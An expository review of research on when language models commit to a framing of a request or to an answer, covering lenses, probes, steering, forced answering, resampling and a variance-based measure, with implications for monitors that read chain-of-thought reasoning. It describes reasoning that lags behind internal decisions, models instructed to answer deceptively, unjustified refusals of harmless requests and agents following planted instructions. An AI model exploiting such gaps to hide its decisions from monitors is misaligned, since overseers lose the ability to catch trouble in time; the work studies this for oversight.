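# Early Commitment to How a Request Is Framed in Language Models, and What It Means for Oversight

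## What early commitment means and how it is measured

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, writes text one piece at a time. Many recent models write out some reasoning before they answer or act, and some operators run monitors that read this reasoning for signs of trouble. The model has processed the whole request before it writes the first word of reasoning. Researchers can often tell from its internal numbers at that point what kind of request it is handling, such as whether it is harmful or harmless, or a test or real use. Early commitment means that this reading of the request, or the behaviour that follows, settles before the reasoning can change it. If that is common, a monitor that reads only the reasoning may detect trouble too late.

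### Framing and decision

Someone who asks for the electrical details of setting off a small amount of firework composition from a distance may be preparing a licensed display or building a weapon, and the words alone don't show which. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper from OpenAI, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave the company's model o3 two versions of this request that sought the same information. o3 fully answered the version phrased as an engineering problem, and its reasoning described the request as a technical calculation. It flatly refused a slightly blunter version, which its reasoning described as a request for instructions for an explosive or incendiary device.

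In each run, the *framing* is the kind of request the model represents the prompt as being, and the *decision* is what the model ends up doing. In o3 the two changed together, but GPT-5 shows that they can differ. When GPT-5 was given the engineering wording, its reasoning included a note that an answer might help someone build an explosive device. It then withheld the specifics, pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to choose between a direct answer, a restricted answer and a refusal with alternatives, so framing a request as risky did not settle which response it would give.

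A model can also recognise a risk and answer unsafely anyway. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built 115 sets of prompts. Each set keeps one task fixed and varies the intent from benign through ambiguous to malicious. When a model answered an ambiguous prompt unsafely, they showed it the prompt again without its answer and asked what response would be appropriate. If the model chose an unrestricted answer, it had failed to detect the risk, but if it chose a restricted answer or a refusal, it could detect the risk and had not acted on it. Both failures were common, and GPT-5.4 stood out for failing to act. The test is indirect, because asking about the proper response may make the model consider a risk that played no part in its original answer.

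A model may also refuse an instruction that it internally represents as harmless, as Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*.

Behaviour is therefore a poor guide to framing, yet most studies measure behaviour and infer the framing from it. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025), for instance, uses an automatic grader that sees the prompt and the final response and rates how far the model complied. This design can establish when a refusal settles, but not that the model had represented the request as harmful by then.

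### Early in depth and early in time

Language models are transformers, and only a little of their construction matters here. The model cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of *layers*. Each layer reads the vector, together with information from earlier tokens, and adds an update:

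$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is what the layer computes. The values of these vectors are the model's *activations*. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks the next token from those scores, appends it to the text and starts again. A reasoning model generates hundreds or thousands of tokens of *chain of thought* this way before it begins its answer.

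"Early" can therefore refer to depth or to time. A signal is early in depth if it appears in the first layers while the model processes a single token, and early in time if it appears at the end of the prompt or in the first tokens of the reasoning. A signal that appears only in the final layer at the last token of the prompt is as late as possible in depth but still precedes all of the reasoning.

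The connection between layers and tokens explains why reasoning can matter. In a standard transformer, information moves up through the layers and forward through the tokens, never back down. A result that first appears in the top layers can reach the bottom layers only after the model has written it out as a token. A chain of thought therefore lets the network process its earlier results again, starting from the bottom layers. A chat model without a chain of thought can't do this before it starts its reply, so it must refuse or comply at the boundary between prompt and response. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that a reasoning model could decide at the end of the prompt, anywhere in the chain of thought, or at the transition from the chain of thought to the answer.

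### Reading the activations

In 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist proposed a simple way to inspect the running vector before the last layer has finished with it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive it by unrolling the update rule. The model's final scores, or *logits*, are

$$\text{logits} = \text{LayerNorm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell}^{L} F_k(h_k)\Big]\,W_U$$

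where LayerNorm rescales the vector and the matrix $W_U$ turns it into one score per token. The *logit lens* drops the sum:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U$$

The result is the next token that the model would favour if all its remaining layers added nothing.

They do add something, of course. On some models the lens yields little of use: in more than half the layers of BLOOM and of a small OPT model, Belrose and colleagues found, its top candidate was often just the token the model had read last. It also overrates some tokens systematically, because different layers encode the same information differently. Their correction, the *tuned lens*, fits a small translation for each layer:

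$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training adjusts the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ to bring the lens's output as close as possible to the model's own final distribution. Because the target is the model's output and not an outside label, training puts little pressure on the lens to learn things that the model itself does not represent.

Even a good lens can give misleading results at the first layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied the tuned lens to ordinary text. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top candidates, against about a third of the final predictions. Later layers replaced almost 80% of those early candidates. The network can guess a common word without any understanding of the prompt. So if a lens shows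 the opening word of a refusal at layer 2, that alone is very weak evidence that the network has detected a harmful request.

A mid-layer reading can also be informative yet differ from the model's output. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models classification tasks preceded by worked examples whose labels were all wrong in the same way, and used the logit lens to read off the answer at each layer. In GPT-J, right and wrong examples led to similar accuracy up to about layer 13, after which accuracy diverged on all but two of the datasets. Zeroing out every layer after the sixteenth raised accuracy with wrong examples from 37% to 48%, and lowered accuracy with right examples by only about 1.5 points. Zeroing only the late attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, had almost the same effect. With wrong examples, the middle layers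 gave more accurate answers than the full model, and later layers overrode those answers by copying the wrong examples.

The lens has a further drawback for framings, because it shows candidates for the next token and a framing need not correspond to any token. At the end of a harmful prompt, the next token is the first word of the reply, so the lens tends to pick up the decision rather than the framing. Researchers can partly get around this. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) identifies the language a model works in at its middle layers by classifying the tokens the lens produces there. That reading may not last either, because the representations shift towards the target language near the final layers. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions more generally that later layers may overwrite a top-ranked token, and that information the model relies on may never rank at the top.

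A *probe* is a small classifier fitted directly to the model's activations, without using the vocabulary. A researcher might collect activations from a thousand harmful and a thousand harmless prompts and train the probe to tell them apart. The probe is usually linear, meaning that it computes $w \cdot h + b$, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and compares the result with a threshold. Researchers usually grade it by AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount how probing between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in activations. They add that researchers still need to consider carefully what they can conclude from its presence.

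One problem is that a probe can rely on any difference between the two groups. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category whose success may reflect which word the model is processing. Harmful prompts likewise tend to contain different words from harmless ones, so a probe for "harmful" may be detecting vocabulary. There are three partial remedies. The first is a text baseline, a classifier given only the words, which shows whether the activations add anything. The second is to use matched prompts, like those of Uppaal and colleagues, which hold the task fixed while the intent changes. The third is to change a single element of the input and check that the probe's output changes to match, as *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) proposes for robot-control models. For example, when the instruction changes from a red mug to a blue bowl,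 a probe for the height of the target object should switch to the bowl's height.

A probe that passes all these checks shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) describes decodability as "necessary for a causal role, but not sufficient for one." The first half is slightly too strong for linear probes, since a network could use information in a form that no weighted sum recovers, but only the second half matters here.

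### Intervening and rerunning

*Steering* tests whether a model uses a direction in its activations. The researcher adds a vector to the activations, $h' = h + \alpha v$, and observes what changes as the model continues. Zhao and colleagues used steering to separate framing from decision. They report that steering along a direction for harmfulness led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, whereas steering along a direction for refusal tended to produce refusals without reversing the models' judgement of harm. *Ablation* instead removes a direction, and so comes closer to testing whether the model was relying on it. Either method can break the network if the change is large. Successful steering also shows only that the direction *can* change behaviour, not that it did so in an ordinary run. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* sets a stricter standard, under which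 steering should reproduce what the model would have done had the input been different.

The remaining two methods measure commitment over the course of the model's reasoning and need no access to activations. In *forced answering*, the researcher cuts the chain of thought short and makes the model answer at once. If an answer forced a tenth of the way through matches the final one, the rest of the reasoning looks unnecessary. Methods that stop reasoning early to save computation rely on this. (Halawi and colleagues use "early exiting" to mean something different, reading an answer from a middle layer.) A forced answer shows how the model responds when interrupted, but without the interruption it might have changed its answer and then changed back. When there are only two possible answers, a random guess will match the final one half the time.

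In *resampling*, the researcher keeps everything up to a chosen point in the reasoning, has the model continue from there many times, and counts how often each outcome occurs. If every run ends the same way, the outcome was settled at that point; otherwise it was still open. Yamaguchi and colleagues generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts and five responses from each chain. For selected prompts, they also restarted the model ten times after each sentence of the reasoning. Researchers can compare results from successive restart points to look for a *commitment point*, after which the preferred answer or action no longer changes.

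Yamaguchi and colleagues note that a model may decide during its chain of thought and still reach the same result every time. Identical outcomes therefore show that the result was "settled" in the sense that the prompt determined it, given this model, but not that the network had already computed it when the prompt ended. The answer to a long multiplication is likewise fixed before anyone starts on it. Showing that the work was already done would require finding the outcome in the activations at the end of the prompt, or showing that tampering with the reasoning makes no difference.

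### Four claims of rising strength

"The model had already made up its mind" can stand for at least four claims:

1. *Readable*: a probe or lens recovers the framing from early activations.
2. *Predictive*: that reading forecasts what the model will end up doing.
3. *Causal*: the framing produces the behaviour, so that changing the one inside the network changes the other.
4. *Final*: nothing that comes later changes the outcome.

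Each requires more evidence than the one before, but a later one can hold even if an earlier one does not. For example, a single trigger word could make a refusal final by the end of the prompt, even if the framing that a probe reads has no effect on the refusal.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) show in *Decodability is Not Causality* that a signal can be easy to read from a model's activations without having much causal effect on its answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to respond deceptively, and had it output "True" or "False". At layer 20, on the last token of the prompt, a probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing the probe's entire direction from the activations flipped only 18% of the answers.

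To find out which parts of the direction affected the model's answers, they decomposed the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a vector as a combination of many simpler features (16,384 in this case). They ranked the features once by how closely each aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Two features appeared in the top 16 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high in both flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equally sized set that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features mainly changed the probe's reading, shifting it about five times as far as removing the shared features did. The model's answers remained well-formed throughout, so the flips were not caused by damage to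 the model.

Their data also show that a probe can cleanly read whether a statement is true even when that does little to predict the model's answer. On a sample of 800 statements, the model was right 40% of the time. If it had lied consistently, it would almost never have been right, and we could have predicted its answers by reversing the truth of each statement. At 40%, knowing whether a statement is true tells us little about what this model will answer.

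This result comes from one model, one layer and one task. The 18% is probably a lower bound on the role of the information, because the network may hold copies of it at other tokens or compute it again in later layers. The direction had a real effect, much larger than that of random features, but a high AUROC does not imply a large effect.

### How much the prompt leaves open

Whether an outcome is final is a matter of degree, and there is a convenient number for it. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, introduced the *read-time share* for agents that may follow instructions planted in the material they read. It carries over to refusals unchanged. Let $p(s)$ be the chance that the model refuses prompt $s$, estimated by running it many times, and let $m$ be the overall refusal rate. If a refusal counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the variance of the outcome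 is $m(1-m)$, and it splits exactly into two parts:

$$m(1-m) = \text{Var}[p(s)] + \mathbb{E}[p(s)(1-p(s))]$$

The first part comes from differences between prompts, and was therefore fixed once the model had read its input. The second comes from differences between runs of the *same* prompt. The read-time share is the first part as a fraction of the whole:

$$V = \frac{\text{Var}[p(s)]}{m(1-m)}$$

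$V$ is 1 if the model always refuses some prompts and never refuses the others, and 0 if it refuses every prompt at the same rate. The activations at the end of the prompt depend only on the prompt, so no probe placed there can account for more than the share $V$ of the variance.

Suppose a model refuses 45 of 100 prompts with probability 0.9, another 45 with probability 0.1, and the last 10 with probability 0.5. The overall refusal rate $m$ is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.25. The refusal probabilities for the first 90 prompts are each 0.4 away from the mean, and those for the other 10 equal it, so $\text{Var}[p(s)] = 0.9 \times 0.4^2 = 0.144$. That gives $V = 0.144/0.25$, or about 0.58. The remaining 42% of the variance is resolved only after the reasoning starts.

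Now give a probe the best score it could possibly have, the true $p(s)$ of each prompt. Over many runs, refusals and compliant answers come from these sources:

| Prompts | Chance of refusal | Share of all refusals | Share of all compliant answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.9 | 81% | 9% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 10% | 10% |
| 45 | 0.1 | 9% | 81% |

If one refusal and one compliant answer are drawn at random, the refusal comes from the prompt with the higher score in about 82% of pairs. The scores tie in another 16%, and ties count half, so the AUROC is about 0.90. At that AUROC, 42% of the variance in the outcome is still undecided, though most readers would take the figure to mean that the outcome is nearly settled.

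The AUROC makes the probe look better than it is because nearly every pair compares two different prompts, so a probe can score well just by ranking prompts. In this example, only about four pairs in a thousand come from the same prompt. Jia and colleagues prove that a score that depends only on the prompt gets exactly 0.5 on those pairs. They therefore recommend reporting the within-prompt AUROC separately, because it shows whether a monitor has any information about the particular run beyond its prompt.

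The same approach works partway through the reasoning. If we rerun the model from a point a fraction $f$ of the way through, $D(f)$ is the share of the remaining variance, $1-V$, that the text so far has fixed. The total share fixed by that point is $V + (1-V)D(f)$. In one small agent, $V$ fell from 0.91 to 0.62 when the agent reasoned before acting.

With few runs per prompt, a naive calculation of $V$ comes out too high because it counts chance differences between prompts as real ones. At four runs each, it would give about 0.68 instead of 0.58 for the example above, so Jia and colleagues apply a correction. $V$ also depends on the choice of prompts. Adding 100 prompts that the model always refuses and 100 that it never refuses would raise $V$ to about 0.86, even though the model treats the original 100 exactly as before. A high value from a test set full of obvious cases is therefore little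 evidence about borderline requests like the firework one.

Finally, $V$ measures only the decision. A model could represent the firework request as risky in every run and still refuse in half of them, and $V$ would reflect only that split. To check whether the framing stayed the same, researchers would have to read it from the activations again in every run.

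## Ordinary questions: when the answer is settled

The point at which an outcome settles is easiest to study with questions that have checkable answers, such as what the capital of Australia is, because the decision is the answer itself and anyone can look up whether it is right. People can disagree about whether a request is harmful.

### Before the reasoning starts

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small chat models four kinds of yes-or-no question. The models had to judge whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a statement about sport is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from clues about the order of some objects. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers took the model's activations at that last colon, before it had written anything. They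 averaged the activations over questions the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and used the difference between the two averages as a probe.

Before a model reasoned, the probe predicted its final answer on new questions with an AUROC of about 0.99 or higher for anachronisms and social actions, and 0.81 to 0.96 for sport. The answer was harder to predict on the ordering puzzles (0.69 to 0.88), where reasoning also helped most. Reasoning first raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90% on these puzzles, but only from 87% to 88% on anachronisms.

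The probe may be detecting something more like a framing than a decision, even though Cox and colleagues trained it on decisions. The models were usually right, so a probe that detected "this sentence is implausible" would score about as well as one that detected "I will answer no". Cox and colleagues think their probe is closer to the first kind. When they converted the probe direction for anachronisms into words, they got general concepts such as "impossible".

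A lens avoids part of this problem, because nobody trains it on the answers. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) asked Gemma-3-4B to name the capital of the country that contains the Sydney Opera House, and to think step by step. They used the logit lens and a variant, the Jacobian lens, which first adjusts each activation for the average effect that the remaining layers would have on it. At the question mark, before the model had written "Australia", "Canberra" was the top word from layer 25 of 34 with the Jacobian lens and from layer 27 with the logit lens.

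They repeated the check on 400 questions and kept the 258 the model answered correctly. The table shows how often a lens ranked the right answer first at one or more positions in the prompt, and how often one ranked a plausible wrong answer first.

| Type of question | Right answer, logit lens | Right answer, Jacobian lens | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 89% | 92% | at most 5% |
| Two linked facts | 39% | 43% | at most 5% |
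| Several steps in a row | 53% | 63% | at most 5% |
| Ordering puzzles | 7% | 5% | 16–20% |

Searching every layer and token gives many opportunities to find the right answer, but just as many to find the wrong one. Ordering puzzles are again the exception, this time with a different model and method.

Zahedi and colleagues did not test whether the model used these early answers. This matters because, in another of their experiments, a word that was readable at a token sometimes had little effect on the answer. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", "Texas" was readable both at "Dallas" and at the last token. Across 40 pairs of such prompts, swapping in another state at the city's name changed the answer to the new state's capital 92% of the time. The same swap at the last token did so at most 8% of the time.

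Cox and colleagues ran a causal test by adding the probe direction to the activations at every token the model wrote, and compared the effect with that of random directions of the same length. The probe direction always flipped more answers, and the gap was widest in the two largest models. Some of the resulting chains of thought contained made-up support for the new answer, such as the claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, the reasoning stayed correct but the conclusion contradicted it. For example, one model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

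The researchers take the contradictions as a sign that the direction can change the answer without going through the written reasoning. But they also steered the model while it wrote the answer, so, as they acknowledge, they may simply have pushed it towards one answer word. Steering only during the reasoning would show whether they did, but not whether the state at the colon produces the answer in an ordinary run.

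A model can also abandon its early answer for a bad argument, even when a probe can read that answer clearly before the model reasons. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they replaced it with subtly false reasoning that implied the opposite answer, between 52% and 78% of answers changed, depending on the model, on the anachronism task, one of those where the probe was almost perfect.

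All five models were ordinary chat models. The researchers also tried GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI trained to reason before it answers. The probe exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms and was much weaker on the other three tasks. Even on anachronisms, steering had almost no more effect than steering along random directions. Cox and colleagues suggest that a model trained this way works out more of its answer in the chain of thought and relies more on what it has written there. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from one model and one way of steering.

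### As the reasoning unfolds

The weak probe results for GPT-OSS-20B might partly reflect the probe. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, and found that linear probes on single tokens predicted the final answer barely better than chance. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token so far and then pool them, worked well. (A poor probe would not explain why steering failed on anachronisms, where the probe was good.)

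They compared three ways of predicting the model's final choice from an unfinished chain of thought: the attention probe, forced answering, and a monitor. The monitor was a separate language model that read the text so far and named the answer the text pointed to, or abstained if there was none. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall across 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, which covers graduate-level science.

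On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the reasoning, and the monitor became as accurate only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over the chain. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference in slope was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so that model's text lagged behind its activations even on the harder questions.

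They call the reasoning "performative" when a model is already confident internally but keeps writing as if it were not. In one example, the probe gave over 90% probability to one meaning of "New World Order" as soon as the prompt ended. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. The label is a little harsh for the general pattern, though. A chain of thought that goes through the options before choosing contains no false statement, and the monitor abstains because the text does not yet include an answer. The gap shows that the answer appears in the text late, which is still a problem for anyone who relies on reading it.

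If the whole chain of thought were for show, the backtracking in it should be too. Boppana and colleagues picked out the DeepSeek-R1 responses in which the probe started at 90% confidence or more and never fell below it, 215 of 522 on MMLU-Redux. These contained 0.020 reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracks per step, against 0.045 in the rest. Such turns were therefore about half as common when the model was confident throughout, but they still occurred. In a question about Python syntax, the probe was 90% confident in an answer that would be right for Python 2, then switched when the model noted in its text that the question was about Python 3. Across all responses, however, the researchers found that neither the turn in the text nor the shift in the probe consistently came first. The pattern varied with the model, the dataset and the length of the window they searched.

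Two other studies used forced answering after every sentence, which gives a finer picture of when the answer stops changing. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, recorded the model's confidence $p_i$ in its preferred answer after sentence $i$. They define the *commitment boundary* as the sentence that raises this confidence most:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

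In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so one sentence usually accounts for most of the increase. On average, the boundary fell nearer the middle of the chain than the end.

They then altered numbers in the reasoning on difficult competition problems, either before or after the boundary. GPT-OSS-20B kept its answer in 61% of runs when a fifth of the numbers before the boundary were altered, and in 95% when a fifth of the numbers after it were altered. Scalena and colleagues call the later reasoning "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has no effect on the answer, but altering half the later numbers changed 28% of answers. The comparison is also uneven, because when only the later text was altered, the model could still read the intact sentence that had settled the answer.

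Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, looked for the last sentence at which the forced answer changed. For Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, they report that the answer changed in only 32% of cases, and that the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. The 32% is an average over very different tasks. It is fair to say the model decided early when it had to choose a tool, where the answer changed in about 1% of cases, but not when it solved mathematics problems with a numerical answer, where it changed in 76%. The rate was 33% for multiple-choice questions and 37% for search queries.

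These figures also depend on smoothing. Forced answers often switch for a sentence or two and then switch back, so Datta and colleagues counted a new answer only once it had lasted for several sentences. On the numerical problems, this cut the average number of changes per chain from about 7 to 1.6.

### What a forced answer misses

The flicker suggests that a forced answer is not always the one the model would have reached on its own. Wang and Zhu (2026) measured the difference directly in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*. They cut each chain of thought off after its first tenth, then forced an answer from that point and, separately, let the model continue freely eight times. With Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, at least six of the eight continuations were correct on 70% of the problems, while the forced answer was correct on 34%.

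One problem was to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, which equals −50. All eight continuations got it right, but the forced answer was 50. In another problem, which applied a function four times in succession, the forced answer was an intermediate value. The forcing phrase seems to make the model output whatever partial result it has.

On MATH-500, the free continuations mostly show that Qwen3-32B can solve the problems. They do not establish Wang and Zhu's conclusion that the model knows the answer before it can say it, because a continuation can do all the remaining reasoning, and the continuations were about as long as the reasoning that had been cut off. Eight fresh attempts, with none of the original reasoning, also came within 1.4 points of the continuations. On GPQA-Diamond, fresh attempts scored 14 to 20 points lower than continuations, which suggests that the first part of the reasoning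 helps on harder questions.

A forced answer can also be wrong when the model would have answered correctly if allowed to continue. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) took 90 points at which a small version of DeepSeek-R1 already had the correct answer, and inserted a sentence claiming that an error had been found and that the answer was something else. The model was right only 32% of the time when forced to answer immediately, but 94% of the time when allowed to continue, about the same as without the false sentence. Someone who saw only the forced answers would have wrongly concluded that the inserted sentence had changed the model's final answer.

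Free continuations show which answer the chain is heading toward, so they are usually more relevant than forced answers for a monitor that may step in before the model acts.

### Whether the remaining reasoning helps

*Early exit* methods stop a model's reasoning once its answer has settled, to save time and money. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 when their probe became confident enough, and used the probe's answer. The body of their paper reports 68% fewer tokens on MMLU-Redux and 50% fewer on GPQA-Diamond, with 97% of the original accuracy on each. The abstract instead gives savings of up to 80% and 30%, respectively, at similar accuracy. Datta and colleagues saved about 500 tokens per question with Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice and numerical problems, and lost less than two points of accuracy.

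The savings depend heavily on the task. A probe that Scalena and colleagues trained on MATH-500 saved 26% of GPT-OSS-20B's tokens on that dataset while keeping 98% of its accuracy. On a set of logic puzzles the same probe saved only 6% of the tokens, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

A stronger claim is that extra reasoning does harm, because a model can reach the right answer and then talk itself out of it. Zhou and colleagues set out what would count as evidence. Let $\pi_t$ be the chance that the model is right if stopped at step $t$, and $\Phi_t$ the chance that it is right if allowed to finish. Stopping gains $\pi_t - \Phi_t$ on average, so it helps only when that is positive. Many probes estimate $\Phi_t$ alone. That cannot settle the matter, because an accurate forecast of the final outcome has already taken into account everything the model is expected to do next:

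$$\mathbb{E}[\Phi_{t+1} \mid \text{text up to } t] = \Phi_t$$

On average, the forecast is equally steady whether continuing improves the answer or makes it worse. For example, two chains may each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, but if stopped now, the first would be right 75% of the time and the second 25%, so only the first should be stopped.

To measure the gap, they found 379 places in the reasoning where the small DeepSeek model had a correct answer, and continued four times from each. They chose these places without looking at how the chain had ended. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average. Harmful overthinking therefore occurs in this model but is uncommon. At 348 of the places, every continuation kept the right answer, and a handful of problems accounted for most of the losses.

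It has a reputation for being common because researchers often plot accuracy against the length of the reasoning among chains that are still running, and the curve falls. This can happen even when no answer changes. If three of four chains have the right answer and two of those three finish, accuracy among the chains still running drops from 75% to 50%. Zhou and colleagues separated the effect of changed answers from the effect of chains finishing, for the same model between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 8.3 points. The chains that kept going improved by 8.5 points, but the departure of chains that were mostly right lowered accuracy by 16.8.

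This leaves little accuracy to gain from stopping early. A perfect rule, one that used the correct answers to stop each chain at its best point, would have raised accuracy by 1.8 points with the small model and 2.5 with a larger one. Wang and Zhu report gains of up to 5.8 points on mathematics from their early-exit method, which they attribute to overthinking. But their method takes a majority vote over eight continuations, each of which goes on reasoning, so the gains do not show that a single chain would have done better by stopping.

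Later reasoning should matter most when the model visibly changes course. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models to reason about mathematics, cryptic crossword clues and sliding-block puzzles, and collected over a million chains of thought. They had GPT-4o mark the chains in which the model dropped one strategy for another, often after a phrase like "Wait, let's re-evaluate". These shifts occurred in about 6.3% of chains, did not become more common with training and were usually associated with lower accuracy. The lower accuracy does not by itself show that changing course does harm, because a model has more reason to change course on a problem it is getting wrong.

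They also showed the model its first attempt with a cue that something needed another look. When the model had been uncertain the first time, this raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 8.4 points. So more reasoning can help an unsure model, even if its spontaneous changes of course seldom do. This fits with Boppana and colleagues' finding, in far larger models, that a visible change of course is better evidence that the answer was unsettled than that the new one is right.

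### What decides the timing

Much of the evidence suggests that models settle on an answer later when the question is harder. DeepSeek-R1's answer was readable early on recall questions and late on graduate-level science questions. Wang and Zhu found that at least three quarters of continuations were correct from 13% of the way through the chain on the easiest mathematics problems, but only from 63% on the hardest. Part of this difference comes from the measure itself, since a model that often fails a problem will take longer to reach three quarters. Difficulty also depends on the model. When Boppana and colleagues gave MMLU-Redux to smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the smallest model's answer was almost unreadable at the start and became clear only in the second half.

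Harder questions take longer to settle only up to a point. When Datta and colleagues used Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of questions at the edge of expert knowledge, the forced answer never changed on 49% of the questions. Only 5% of the answers were right. When a question is far too hard, the model's answer can settle at once because reasoning doesn't improve it, so an early answer is no sign that the model knows the right one.

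How much reasoning helps depends more on the number of dependent steps in a task than on its general difficulty. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) compared the accuracy of two chat models on 25 tasks with and without reasoning. In one group of tasks, people repeatedly swap objects and the model must say who ends up with what. Without reasoning, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 27%, 19% and 13% with three, five and seven objects, no better than guessing. With reasoning, it scored 82%, 84% and 74%. On plausibility questions about sport, which need only a fact or two, reasoning raised its score only from 70% to 75%.

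Each swap depends on the one before, and a transformer has a limited number of layers to work through them before it outputs a token. Ordering puzzles require a similar series of steps, which would explain why both Cox and colleagues and Zahedi and colleagues found so little of the answer in advance.

Training matters too, though its effect is harder to isolate. Scalena and colleagues found that the model family made more difference than the difficulty of the task: Gemma 4 typically reached its commitment boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. Their results seem to contradict those of Boppana and colleagues because the two studies tested models on different questions. Scalena and colleagues dropped every case in which the model was right without reasoning, and those easy cases produced the early answers on MMLU-Redux.

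When the commitment point is measured as a fraction of the chain, it also depends on how long the model continues after it has an answer. If two models both need 300 tokens to solve a problem, and one stops at 400 while the other checks its work until 1,500, the first commits 75% of the way through and the second 20%. Reasoning effort is adjustable in GPT-OSS-20B, and in Datta and colleagues' results on numerical problems, 28% of the model's reasoning came after the last change of answer at medium effort and 52% at high effort, with the same trained network. An early commitment point, measured this way, may only mean that the model was set to reason for longer.

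## Harmful or harmless: how the judgement forms from layer to layer

Framing and decision are easier to tell apart in requests that may be harmful than in factual questions. In *SafeDepth*, an experiment by Li and Harris (2026) includes a request for a tutorial that teaches developers to find and repair weaknesses in login systems, paired with a request for one that teaches attackers to exploit them. A chat model can begin its two replies differently only if the difference between the requests reaches the vector of the prompt's last token by the top layer.

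### The first full account

In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained two deliberately weak classifiers, a linear one and a small neural network, to tell malicious questions from normal ones using that vector at each layer. They tested models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. At the embedding layer, which only looks up a stored vector for each token, accuracy was close to chance. It was close to 80% after the first transformer layer and passed 95% a few layers later. Base models, which have had no safety training, gave about the same results. They concluded that models learn the distinction from ordinary text, before safety training.

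They then used the logit lens to see what the later layers did. In Llama-2-7B-chat, which has 32 layers, the lowest layers produced meaningless tokens. From about layer 16 to layer 24, the top candidates were emotional words, positive for normal questions and negative for malicious ones. The remaining layers turned these into the opening words of an answer or a refusal. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Safety Representation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in Llama-3-8B, where benign prompts produced "sure" and "glad" and malicious ones "sorry" and "unfortunately". The base version of Llama-2-7B produced neutral words such as "answer" for both kinds of question. On this account, the model can already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones before safety training, and the training connects that distinction to a refusal.

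"Emotion" probably overstates what happens in the middle stage. Refusals often start with "sorry" or "unfortunately", so the middle layers seem to show an early draft of the decision, which the lens tends to pick up at the end of a prompt. Base models lack this draft because they don't routinely refuse requests.

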